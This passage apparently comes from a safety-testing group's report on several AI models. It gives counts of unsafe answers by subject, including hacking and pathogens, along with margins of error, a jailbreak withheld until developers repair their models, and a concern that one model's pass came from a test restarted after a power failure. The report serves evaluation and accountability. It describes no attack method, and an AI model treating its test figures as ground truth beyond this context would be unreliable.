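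| 4 | D | 5 January | Stopped by a power failure | 201 of 212 |
| 5 | D | 5 January | Finished | 475 of 500 |
| 6 | Sealed member | 5 January | Finished | Withheld; the regulator has the score |
| 7 | C, repaired model | 2 March | Finished, on new questions | 478 of 500 |

Unsafe answers by subject come next:

| Subject | A | B | C, January | C, March | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (100 questions) | 6 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
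| Pathogens and chemicals (200) | 4 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Other subjects (200) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 40 | 22 | 25 |

The rest of the report explains what readers need to interpret the scores:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the group tested | Hashes of each model's configuration and of both sets of questions; all safeguards on, one attempt per question |
| Margin of error | About 12 answers either way for C's January score, and 8 to 10 for the others |
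| Corrections | None; no questions struck out |
| Withheld | The questions, until the group retires them; one jailbreak, until every affected developer has repaired its model |
| Outside check | The auditor regraded all of D's answers and a random sample of the others, and found no errors that changed a result |
| Members' replies | C describes its repair; D says it is working on the hacking failures |
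| Next results | Tests on 6 April, report due on 5 July |

Given the margins, a gap of five answers could easily be luck, so these totals don't justify ranking A above D. Luck alone would produce a rise as large as C's, from 460 to 478, only about once in a hundred times, and the register shows that C retook the test only once, so it didn't pick the best of several attempts.

D scored exactly the pass mark, although its model did worst on hacking. An earlier run was interrupted after 212 questions, with 201 safe answers. At that rate the model would have finished with about 474, one short of a pass, and the restart gave it another chance. The auditor should check the data centre's records of the power failure. The group could also change its rules so that an interrupted test resumes at the next question instead of starting again.
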